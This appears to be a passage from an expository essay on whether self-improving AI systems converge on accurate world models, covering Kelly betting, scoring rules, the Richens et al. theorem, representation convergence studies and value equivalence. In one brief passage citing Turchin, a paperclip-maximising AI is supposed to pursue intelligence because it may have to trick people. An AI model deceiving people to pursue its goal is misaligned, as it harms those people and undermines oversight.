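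Sometimes the reaction comes before the agent has looked. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would look out of the window to check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that it wouldn't look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks each prediction equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which it currently values at only 50 cents. It therefore expects to do better by not looking, even though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes.

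These cases support Bostrom's remark that some agents gain from ignorance in their dealings with others, but they are a limited exception to premise 2. In the bridge case, the driver who can see is harmed because the other driver knows she can. If rivals can't tell whether an agent is informed, its knowledge doesn't change their behavior, and Good's theorem applies again. Such an agent often has a reason to hide what it knows, and it has a reason to stay ignorant only when it can't hide it.

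### A gambler whose winnings are measured in bits

Good proved that evidence has some value but gave no general measure of how much. For one kind of agent, the value of evidence is exactly the number of bits it provides. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied such an agent, a gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests everything he wins.

Let him bet at even odds on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. On each toss he divides all his money, putting a fraction $b$ on heads and the rest on tails. Bets on opposite sides cancel, so a 60–40 split has the same effect as staking 20% of his money on heads and keeping the remainder. The winning side pays double. His wealth is therefore multiplied by $2b$ after a head and by $2(1-b)$ after a tail, and its base-2 logarithm grows on average by

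$$G = 0.6\log_2 2b + 0.4\log_2 2(1-b) = 1 - \left(0.6\log_2\frac{1}{b} + 0.4\log_2\frac{1}{1-b}\right)$$

per toss. The part in brackets is the average log loss of someone who gives heads a probability of $b$, the same quantity that determined the code length for the coin. Growth is fastest when $b$ equals the true chance of heads, so a gambler who wants his money to grow as fast as possible should split it according to his beliefs.

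A gambler who knows the odds gains 0.029 bits of growth per toss. One who believes the chance of heads is 70% bets too much and loses 0.004 bits per toss. The difference of 0.033 bits is exactly the gap between their log losses, and it compounds with each toss. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online explanation that uses the same coin, gives a player $100 and 300 tosses. Betting a flat $1 on heads each time earns $60 on average. If 180 of the 300 tosses land heads, the gambler who knows the odds ends up with about $42,000, and the one who believes 70% has about $48 left.

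Kelly proved a more general result about a gambler who gets early, possibly garbled news of the results over a private wire. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire raises the gambler's best possible growth rate by exactly the rate at which it carries information, even if the bookmaker's odds are wrong.

The value of a more accurate forecast also depends heavily on whether the agent can reinvest its winnings. Kelly contrasts his gambler with a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. With the 60% coin, he bets on heads whether he thinks the chance of heads is 51%, 60% or 90%, so he makes an average of 20 cents a week regardless. Improving his forecast from 90% to 60% would cut his average log loss by 0.449 bits a toss but would not increase his average winnings.

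Even a gambler who reinvests should maximize his growth rate only if growth is his goal. If he wanted the highest expected wealth after a fixed number of tosses, he would stake everything on heads every time, though he would probably end up with nothing. Kelly accepted that in a game of fixed length, the right choice depends on how much the gambler minds going broke. He also pointed out that how much errors matter in a communication system generally depends on things outside it, so the average harm they do can't be equated with a number of bits. An agent that builds up resources by reinvesting them is roughly in the position of Kelly's gambler, while an agent that earns a fixed amount for each task it completes is closer to the man with one dollar.

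### Accuracy that changes no decision

The fruit farmer also has only two options. Frost would do damage worth four times the cost of covering her trees, so she should cover them whenever the chance of frost is above 25%. A change in her forecast affects her decision only if it crosses that threshold, as a move from 20% to 30% does but a move from 60% to 90% does not.

The table gives the value of three changes to her forecast, assuming that she faces many nights with the same true chance of frost.

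| True chance of frost | Old forecast | New forecast | Log loss saved per night (bits) | Money saved per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.326 | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 0.225 | −0.2 |

The change that saves the most bits is worth nothing, while one that saves an eighth as many is worth 0.2 a night. The last row is stronger evidence against premise 2. A forecast of 20% is much closer to the true 30% than a forecast of 60%, and it has a lower log loss, but it falls below 25%, so the farmer stops covering her trees and loses money. Good's theorem allows this because it concerns what an agent expects, and a farmer who believes the 20% forecast expects to save money by leaving her trees uncovered.

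A self-improvement process that kept whatever lowered the farmer's log loss would keep all three changes, but one that kept whatever raised her income would keep only the change in the middle row. Premise 2 can therefore fail for a particular change even when the goal depends on what is being forecast.

### Sources of information with no ranking

So far each forecast has been about a single event. Information sources can also differ in what they are about, and then which one is better may depend on the goal. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that source A is at least as good as source B for every goal if and only if B is a degraded copy of A. That is, someone who had only A's readings could imitate B by altering them at random.

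If B is a degraded copy of A, it can't be better, because anyone with A could add the random errors and then do whatever they would have done with B. It is harder to prove the converse, that if B is not a degraded copy of A, then B is better for some goal.

Some sources pass this test. Levinstein compares two opinion polls, one of 5,000 people and one of 50. Someone with the larger poll could throw away all but 50 answers at random, so everybody should prefer it. He also describes two reliable forecasters of a ball game. Carol always gives the home team either an 80% or a 20% chance, and Bob always gives it 60% or 40%. Carol is the better adviser for any bet. If she gives each forecast equally often, someone could produce forecasts as good as Bob's by randomly swapping her 80% and 20% forecasts a third of the time.

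For many pairs of sources, neither is a degraded copy of the other. Suppose the world is in one of three equally likely states, and one sensor lights up only in state 1 while another lights up only in state 3. Identifying the state takes 1.585 bits, and each sensor alone provides 0.918 bits. Neither sensor's output can be processed to reproduce the other's, because knowing that the state is not 1, for example, doesn't reveal whether it is 2 or 3.

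An agent that gets a reward of 1 for correctly saying whether the world is in state 1 will always be right if it has the state-1 sensor. If it has the state-3 sensor instead, it will be right two-thirds of the time, which it could match without a sensor by always answering "no", so the 0.918 bits from that sensor are worthless to it. For an agent that has to recognise state 3, the state-3 sensor is the useful one and the state-1 sensor is worthless. An agent that has to name the exact state does equally well with either.

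A sensor that provides more information can also be less useful to an agent. If the state-1 sensor gave the wrong reading 10% of the time, it would provide only 0.479 bits. The agent that cares about state 1 would still be right 90% of the time using this sensor, so the agent should prefer it to a perfect state-3 sensor, which provides almost twice as much information.

An agent that can use both sensors should do so, since either one alone gives a degraded version of the information from the pair. In this sense more information is better for every goal, and Blackwell's ordering supports premise 2. But a system with limited memory or attention has to choose what information to use, and systems with different goals will choose differently. Two such systems could each improve their forecasts for years while learning about different things.

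### Decisions an agent can't foresee

Unlike the farmer, a general-purpose system usually doesn't know exactly which decision it faces, and this is the best reason to think that something like log loss would matter to it. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish 1989) shows how to compare forecasters with a method that covers both simple two-way decisions and the usual scores for forecasts. Levinstein uses a version of this result to work out what a forecast is worth to an agent that doesn't yet know how it will use it.

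Every choice about whether to act on the possibility of some event has a cutoff $q$, which is 25% for the farmer. An agent that gives the event a probability of $x$ acts if $x$ is above $q$. With the stakes scaled to 1, the agent loses $1-q$ if it doesn't act and the event happens, and $q$ if it acts and the event doesn't happen. The weight $m(q)$ that the agent puts on decisions with cutoff $q$ is how likely it thinks they are multiplied by how much is at stake in them.

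If the event happens, a forecast of $x$ will have led to the wrong choice in every decision with a cutoff above $x$. If the event doesn't happen, it will have led to the wrong choice in every decision with a cutoff below $x$. The agent's expected losses in the two cases are

$$g_1(x) = \int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_0(x) = \int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq$$

Now let $m(q) = \frac{1}{q(1-q)}$, which puts extra weight on decisions with very low or very high cutoffs. The integrals become $-\ln x$ and $-\ln(1-x)$. Dividing them by $\ln 2$ gives the log loss in bits when the event happens and when it doesn't. Log loss is therefore the total loss from bad decisions for an agent that expects to face this mix of cutoffs.

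Any other weighting that gives some weight to every range of cutoffs also produces a strictly proper score. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) explains strict propriety as the requirement that an agent expect its own probabilities to be the most accurate. An agent that judges forecasts by such a score therefore never expects to do better by changing its probability, unless it learns something new.

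This explains the odd last row of the farmer's table. When the true chance of frost is 30%, a forecast of 20% leads to mistakes only in decisions with cutoffs between 20% and 30%. A forecast of 60% leads to mistakes for all cutoffs between 30% and 60%, with the largest losses near 60%. The farmer's cutoff happened to be 25%, so only the 20% forecast misled her. If all cutoffs were equally likely and the stakes were the same, the average loss from the 60% forecast would be nine times that from the 20% forecast, so an agent that didn't know its cutoff should choose the 20% forecast.

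The argument supports accuracy in general better than it supports log loss. Weighting all cutoffs equally gives the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Log loss gives a cutoff of 1% about 25 times the weight of a cutoff of 50%. Levinstein shows that this difference can affect which information an agent should want. Suppose a fan gives her team a 50% chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her estimate to 75% or 25%, or she can take a 20% chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. She should find out who is pitching if her forecast is judged by the Brier score, but take the gamble if it is judged by log loss.

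Log loss isn't a perfect fit for most people's decisions either. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot to him because it affects how much he should pay for insurance. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no effect on anything he might do, although it would count as a large error under log loss if the house did burn down.

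Accuracy is also worth more on some subjects than on others. As Levinstein says, people are much more likely to have to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, but saving a bit on either reduces total log loss by the same amount. An agent that knows little about its future decisions still has reason to improve its forecasts on a wide range of subjects. A system that an outer program grades on a fixed set of tasks is more like the farmer, because the tasks determine its cutoffs in advance. Extra accuracy raises its score only when it moves a forecast across one of those cutoffs.

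## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

Better forecasts help with most goals, but a system might find other ways to do well. Premise 3, that broad competence requires an accurate world model, rules this out for systems with a wide enough range of abilities. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. If he was right, self-improvement could make systems more and more capable without improving their forecasts.

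### The good regulator theorem

An early formal argument for premise 3 came from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, so their best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable.

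Consider a greenhouse with a heater and a fan, where the weather is either cold or hot. Running the heater on cold days and the fan on hot days keeps the temperature at 20°C, while tossing a coin to choose between them would make it vary. The best regulator therefore has one fixed response to each kind of weather. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises entropy must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret the list of responses as a model of the system, with "heater" representing cold weather and "fan" representing hot weather.

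Such a list may contain no information about the system. If the greenhouse had shutters that kept it at 20°C in any weather, the best regulator would keep them closed every day. This regulator also counts as a model because it has a fixed response to each kind of weather, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and colleagues raise this objection and cite John Wentworth's 2021 discussion of it. Even the heater-and-fan list is a poor model, because nobody could use it to forecast tomorrow's weather or work out what the heater would do on a hot day. The theorem also doesn't require success in the ordinary sense, since a greenhouse that stays at exactly 45°C has the lowest possible entropy even if its plants die.

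### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

To support premise 3, a theorem would have to derive predictions of how the environment changes from an agent's success at a range of tasks. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities.

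The simplest goals are to reach a particular state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals consist of $n$ sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, where $n$ is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it must compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

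The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random and that it is competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must succeed at least 40%. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works, how it was trained, or whether it is rational. The theorem that Omohundro adapted instead assumes consistent choices, and it allows an agent's beliefs to be badly wrong. Success depends on what actually happens, so an assumption about success can link the agent to the true probabilities.

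The proof gives a method for recovering those probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose someone wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. They give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it raises its left arm, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens at most $k$ times. It also succeeds if it raises its right arm, then pushes the door ten times, and the door opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it does best by choosing the more likely alternative, and the arm it raises first shows which one it chose.

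If the door opens 30% of the time, the chances are as follows.

| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Choice if $\delta = 0$ | Choice if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | More | More |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More | More |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More | Either |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most | Either |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most | At most |

A perfect robot switches from "more" to "at most" at $k = 3$, the median number of openings. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 30%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose any alternative that is at least half as likely as the other, so it may switch anywhere from $k = 2$ to $k = 4$, which puts the estimate between 20% and 40%. More pushes would narrow this range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

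Each value of $k$ plays the same role as the fruit farmer's cutoff. The farmer's one decision shows only whether she thinks the chance of frost is above 25%. The robot faces cutoffs across the whole range, and it can't do well at every cutoff if its estimate is far from the truth. Levinstein argued that an agent that doesn't know its cutoffs should want accurate forecasts. The theorem is a kind of converse. It shows that an agent that already does well at many cutoffs must have accurate forecasts.

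### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 of the paper limits the error in each recovered probability. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal of depth 101 allows 50 trials, because the first action uses one sub-goal and each trial uses two. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the limit on the model's error at this depth is 0.07 if $\delta = 0$ and 0.10 if $\delta = 0.5$. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may succeed at only a tenth of the best possible rate, and its limit is 0.22 at this depth but 0.022 at a depth of 10,001. Even a modest success rate at very long goals therefore requires an accurate model.

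Richens and colleagues also state that when $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error scales as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$. For a perfect agent, making $n$ a hundred times larger divides this limit by a hundred, but divides the limit in the formula by only ten. Both can be correct because both are upper limits. The formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and spread of the number of successes and holds for every $n$ and $\delta$. The faster rate relies on the distribution of successes approaching a bell curve, which requires many trials.

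The formula is cautious, as the exact probabilities for 50 trials of a transition with a probability of 0.5 show. A perfect agent switches at 25, which gives the exact answer. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ can switch anywhere from 23 to 27, so the error is at most 0.04, well below the limit of 0.10.

The theorem sets only an upper limit on the model's error, so a self-improving system can accept a change that improves its performance but makes its model less accurate. If one version has $\delta = 0.5$ and its successor has $\delta = 0$, the limit falls from 0.10 to 0.07, but the actual error could still rise from 0.02 to 0.05. The theorem therefore supports the weak convergence claim only over the long run, for systems that have to succeed at longer and longer goals.

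The result also doesn't guarantee good compression, because the recovered model can be badly wrong about rare transitions. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.07 adds only about 0.015 bits to the average log loss. But if the true probability is one in a thousand, the error limit at depth 101 for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. With 50 trials, zero successes is the most likely result for any transition with a probability below about 1.4%. A perfect agent will therefore make the same choices in this test whether the transition happens once in a hundred attempts or never. The recovered model gives such a transition a probability of zero, so the log loss is infinite when it happens.

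Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not need to learn about rare transitions. Omohundro's agent, by contrast, remembered its meeting with a tiger because its life could depend on remembering. The theorem doesn't cover such cases. Its only measure of performance is whether the agent achieves its goal, and it assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal mistakes.

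### Immediate goals and broad goals

The formula gives no useful limit when $n = 1$. To find out whether this is a weakness of the method or a fact about short-sighted agents, Richens and colleagues studied agents whose goals concern only the next state. Their Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model from which anyone could recover the transition probabilities.

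Suppose a door has two levers, and the agent's goal is to open it with a single pull. If both levers work equally often, an agent that always pulls the left one does as well as possible, whether they work 1% or 99% of the time. Its choice shows at most that the left lever is no worse than the right one. An acceptance test that grades only the immediate results of single actions could therefore select a system that gets the best possible score but knows very little about how its environment works. Premise 3 requires goals that depend on what happens over many steps.

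Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth, but the proof uses only a small set of these goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the requirement further by using goals with just two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row.

The sticky door opens with probability 0.3, so a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to a single opening, but prefers a single opening to four failures in a row (probability 0.240). Anyone who saw these two choices could work out that the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time. With goals of this kind, the error in this estimate falls roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$ for agents that don't choose at random and whose failure rate is below one half.

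But recovering the whole model still requires goals that test every transition. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action can lead to five different states, there are 500 transitions. An agent whose goals involve only 50 of them could be fully competent at those goals while knowing nothing about the other 450. Researchers use the term "value equivalence" for models that are accurate only where the goals require it. "Broad competence" in premise 3 therefore has to mean competence at goals that depend on most of the environment. This definition makes the premise easier to prove, but fewer systems satisfy its condition.

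### Testing and extending the theorem

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, training ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The possible results of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.157 is large and one of 0.034 is fairly small.

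The method worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and at that rate the formula gives no useful limit on the error. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as agents became able to handle deeper goals.

However, every agent in the experiment had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that someone can recover a model from an agent's behavior when the agent has one. It provides no independent evidence that agents without an explicit model acquire one implicitly. Other researchers have looked for implicit models by training a second program, called a probe, to read information such as the positions on a game board from a network's internal activity. According to the paper, the weakness of this method is that it can be unclear whether the model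 is in the network or partly in the probe.

Theorem 1 covers only agents that never choose at random. Cifuentes extends it to agents that do, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. He needs this condition because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. For $m$ trials, his limit is

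$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For 50 trials of a transition with probability 0.5, the limit is 0.11 for a perfect agent that can randomise and 0.18 for one with $\delta = 0.4$. For agents that don't randomise, the limits are 0.07 and 0.09. Random choice can replace some, but not all, knowledge of the environment.

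Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see the state of its environment. A robot with no sensors could wander at random and occasionally push the door, and because the goals have no deadline, it would eventually complete the ten pushes. Its only real decision would be which arm to raise at the start. To choose correctly, it would need to know how often the door opens, although it could never see this happen. The theorem shows what the robot would have to know, but not that any learning process could produce such an agent.

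This extension depends on defining goals by the true state of the environment. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, an agent can be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open what anyone could recover in less extreme cases, and adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. How far the theorem applies to a real system therefore depends partly on whether its score reflects the true state of the environment or only what the system can observe.

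### New environments and causal models

The theorem also assumes that the transition probabilities never change. Zhu describes a harder problem, in which a generalist agent moves between environments such as homes, offices and warehouses and must learn from experience how each one behaves.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied this kind of adaptation in 2024. Richens and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what depends on what, as well as how often things happen together.

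For example, air pressure moves the needle of a barometer. An agent that can't touch the needle might learn exactly how often each combination of pressure and needle position follows each of its actions. This is enough to plan for any goal, but it doesn't show whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. The difference matters if somebody glues the needle in place, because the agent needs to know that the weather will keep changing. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

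This is another reason to expect self-improvement to produce better world models, but only if the acceptance test includes unfamiliar environments. A process that always grades systems in the same environment doesn't require them to learn what causes what.

### Having a model and using one

Theorem 1 shows that a competent agent's policy must contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan or knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense.

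A program could store the right action for every goal and history in an enormous table, and look up what to do without computing a forecast. Anyone with access to the table could still recover the transition probabilities by comparing its entries for different goals, so the program has a world model on the broad definition.

The theorem is therefore consistent with part of Brooks's view. A capable agent might work by reacting, with no component that simulates the world, but if it is competent at enough long goals, its reactions must contain the information that such a component would need. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent without an explicit model doesn't let developers avoid the difficulty of learning about the world. The theorem is good support for premise 3 as a claim about the information in capable systems, but much weaker support for it as a claim about how they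 are built, because the program with the table and a program that plans could behave identically.

### Whether separate systems store the same model

If two agents are competent in the same environment, their estimates of its transition probabilities must both be close to the true values, and therefore to each other. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the estimates of two perfect agents tested with goals of depth 101 can differ by at most 0.14. The agents therefore converge in what they know, but they may store it differently, and how they store it matters more for the strong convergence claim.

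Researchers who study this question compare representations, the lists of numbers a neural network produces internally when it processes an input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. The reasoning, which *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises, is that images, texts and sounds are partial views of one underlying reality, so networks that learn from any of them should move toward the same representation of its statistical structure.

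To compare a vision network with a language network, Huh and his co-authors used pictures paired with text. The vision network processes the pictures and the language network processes the texts. For each pair, the researchers find the $k$ pictures whose representations are closest to that picture's, and the $k$ texts whose representations are closest to that text's. They then count how many pairs appear on both lists. If $\mathcal{N}_k(x_i^A)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of item $i$ in network $A$, the score for $N$ items is

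$$\text{m-kNN}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\mathcal{N}_k(x_i^A)\cap\mathcal{N}_k(x_i^B)\right|}{k}$$

This is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. If a picture of a dog on a beach and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, the pair contributes 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score slightly under 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. Huh and his co-authors also used measures that compare the whole arrangement of the representations, and reported that both kinds of score were higher for more capable language models.

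*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two faults in this evidence. The first concerns a network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each input. Measures of the whole arrangement give even unrelated networks a positive score, and the score rises with width. In the comparisons the paper repeats, some networks used about eight times as many numbers per input as there were inputs. The second concerns depth, which is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if they had nothing in common.

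To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong text, and repeated the comparison many times. Any remaining similarity had to be due to chance. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. If 95% of the shuffled scores were below 0.40 and the real score was 0.55, the corrected score would be 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 0.25.

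The correction made a large difference to the measures of the whole arrangement. The correlation between the most widely used of these measures and the ability of the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. The distances between neighbours also didn't match across networks. Gröger and colleagues conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how they arrange the whole collection.

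Two later papers dispute how to interpret this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related within small regions, whereas the other measures cover the whole collection and also depend on numerical distances. The measures may therefore disagree because of distances rather than scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the measures by how demanding they are. They rank the agreement that the original hypothesis predicts as the most demanding, and neighbour overlap, the evidence for it, among the least demanding. On either view, researchers have good evidence of partial similarity but little evidence that networks approach a single shared representation.

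### A test with world models

The networks in these comparisons process pictures and text but don't predict the results of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to premise 3 in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained a predictor on top of each of several existing vision networks to forecast how that network would represent the next image, given recent images and actions. They used five simulated environments, including a maze, a pushing task and a rope.

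Three of the vision networks, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, were vision transformers of similar design trained by different methods. As the predictors trained, those built on SigLIP and MAE became more similar to one built on DINOv2, as measured by neighbour overlap. This similarity usually fell when training began and then rose again, often without the predictors becoming more like their own vision networks, so it wasn't simply inherited from those networks. This is reasonable evidence that learning to predict the same environment can make representations more alike.

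The fourth network, ResNet, has an older design, and the predictor built on it stayed dissimilar to the others. Design seems to matter separately from ability. The ResNet predictor was the weakest at planning in four of the five environments, but in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors built on three larger versions of DINOv2, which succeeded 72% to 74% and were much more similar to the reference model. Longer training didn't close the gap in similarity, and the other predictors didn't keep growing more similar to each other.

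Li and colleagues also tested whether one predictor could use another's representations. They joined the first three layers of one to the last three of another and trained only the small networks connecting them. With DINOv2 at the front and SigLIP at the back, the combination succeeded 90% of the time in the maze, compared with 100% for each predictor alone. In a harder environment with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. With MAE at the front and DINOv2 at the back, success fell to 74% in the maze and 2% in the environment with the wall. The predictors evidently shared some useful information, but they were far from interchangeable.

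These results give the strong convergence claim little support. Every predictor had the same design, so the experiment couldn't show designs becoming more alike. The clearest remaining difference was between vision networks with different designs. The agreement between vision and language networks doesn't support the strong claim either, because if networks with different designs can learn similar representations, a system has less need to change its design to learn them.

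The similarities may also have causes that wouldn't apply to every self-improving system. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier research attributes them to shared training data, scale and training objectives. People chose the data and objectives for all of these networks, and Li and colleagues trained every predictor to forecast. Systems that improve toward different goals might observe different parts of the world and keep different information about it. None of these experiments tested such systems.

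## Accuracy only where the goal depends on it

A system that values prediction only as a means has no reason to correct errors that don't affect its goal. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, expects a self-improving AI to optimise its ability to reach its own goals, not its general intelligence. In his example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would improve the abilities that lead to more paper clips and neglect those needed to write poetry. He adds that it might still pursue general intelligence, because it may have to trick people or build machinery.

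If Turchin is right, systems with different goals will get better at predicting different things. The weak convergence claim would then hold only in a reduced form. Each system would improve its forecasts of whatever its goal depends on, and its other forecasts could get worse.

### Models that plan equally well

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have made this objection exact. Many of their agents plan by estimating the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent starts with a guess $v$ and improves it with a calculation called the Bellman update:

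$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The model's predictions about the next state enter only through the average of $v(S')$.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model, however badly one of them predicts observations. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 0 and half the time to a state worth 10. A model in which the action always leads to a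 third state, worth 5, gives the same update, but its log loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to the two states that actually occur.

A model can also be wrong about things that have nothing to do with reward. For example, an agent might observe a panel of eleven lamps, each of which independently has a 10% chance of switching on or off at each step. The agent bets on whether the first lamp will be on or off next, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The other ten lamps have no effect on the reward.

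| The agent's model | Bits per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Right about all eleven lamps | 5.16 | 0.9 |
| Right about the first lamp, 50% for the others | 10.47 | 0.9 |
| Right about the first lamp, expects the others to switch 90% of the time | 30.52 | 0.9 |
| Right about the other ten lamps, 50% for the first | 5.69 | 0.5 |

The second model is ideal for the bet but hardly compresses the observations, since writing down the state of every lamp takes 11 bits. The fourth compresses them almost twice as well but is useless for the bet. An acceptance test that measured log loss would rank the fourth model above the second, and one that measured reward would reverse that order. The first three models also earn the same reward, so a process that tested only reward could replace the first with the third and record no drop in reward.

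This example works only if the ten irrelevant lamps are partly predictable. If they were fair coin tosses, every model would need at least ten bits for them, and a model that got the first lamp right and gave the others 50% would be the best possible compressor. The example also depends on which policies are considered. The first three models are value equivalent for policies that look only at the first lamp, including the best policy. But they assign different values to a policy of betting on whatever the seventh lamp shows, because its future success depends on how long the first and seventh lamps keep matching.

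### Objective mismatch

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model and plans with it. Developers usually train the model to give high probability to the transitions the agent has seen, which is equivalent to lowering its log loss, but they want the plans to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

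They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on transitions from expert runs tended to get more reward, though with a lot of scatter. They found no clear trend when they measured likelihood on transitions from the whole range of states and actions. This is roughly what one would expect from value equivalence, since most of those transitions have little to do with the task.

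Lambert and colleagues also took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes that would reduce its reward without reducing its likelihood. Altering only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, lowered the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. A model can therefore perform much worse than a nearly identical one and still look just as accurate. But the researchers were looking for such a model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that predictive accuracy and the quality of an agent's actions are often uncorrelated.

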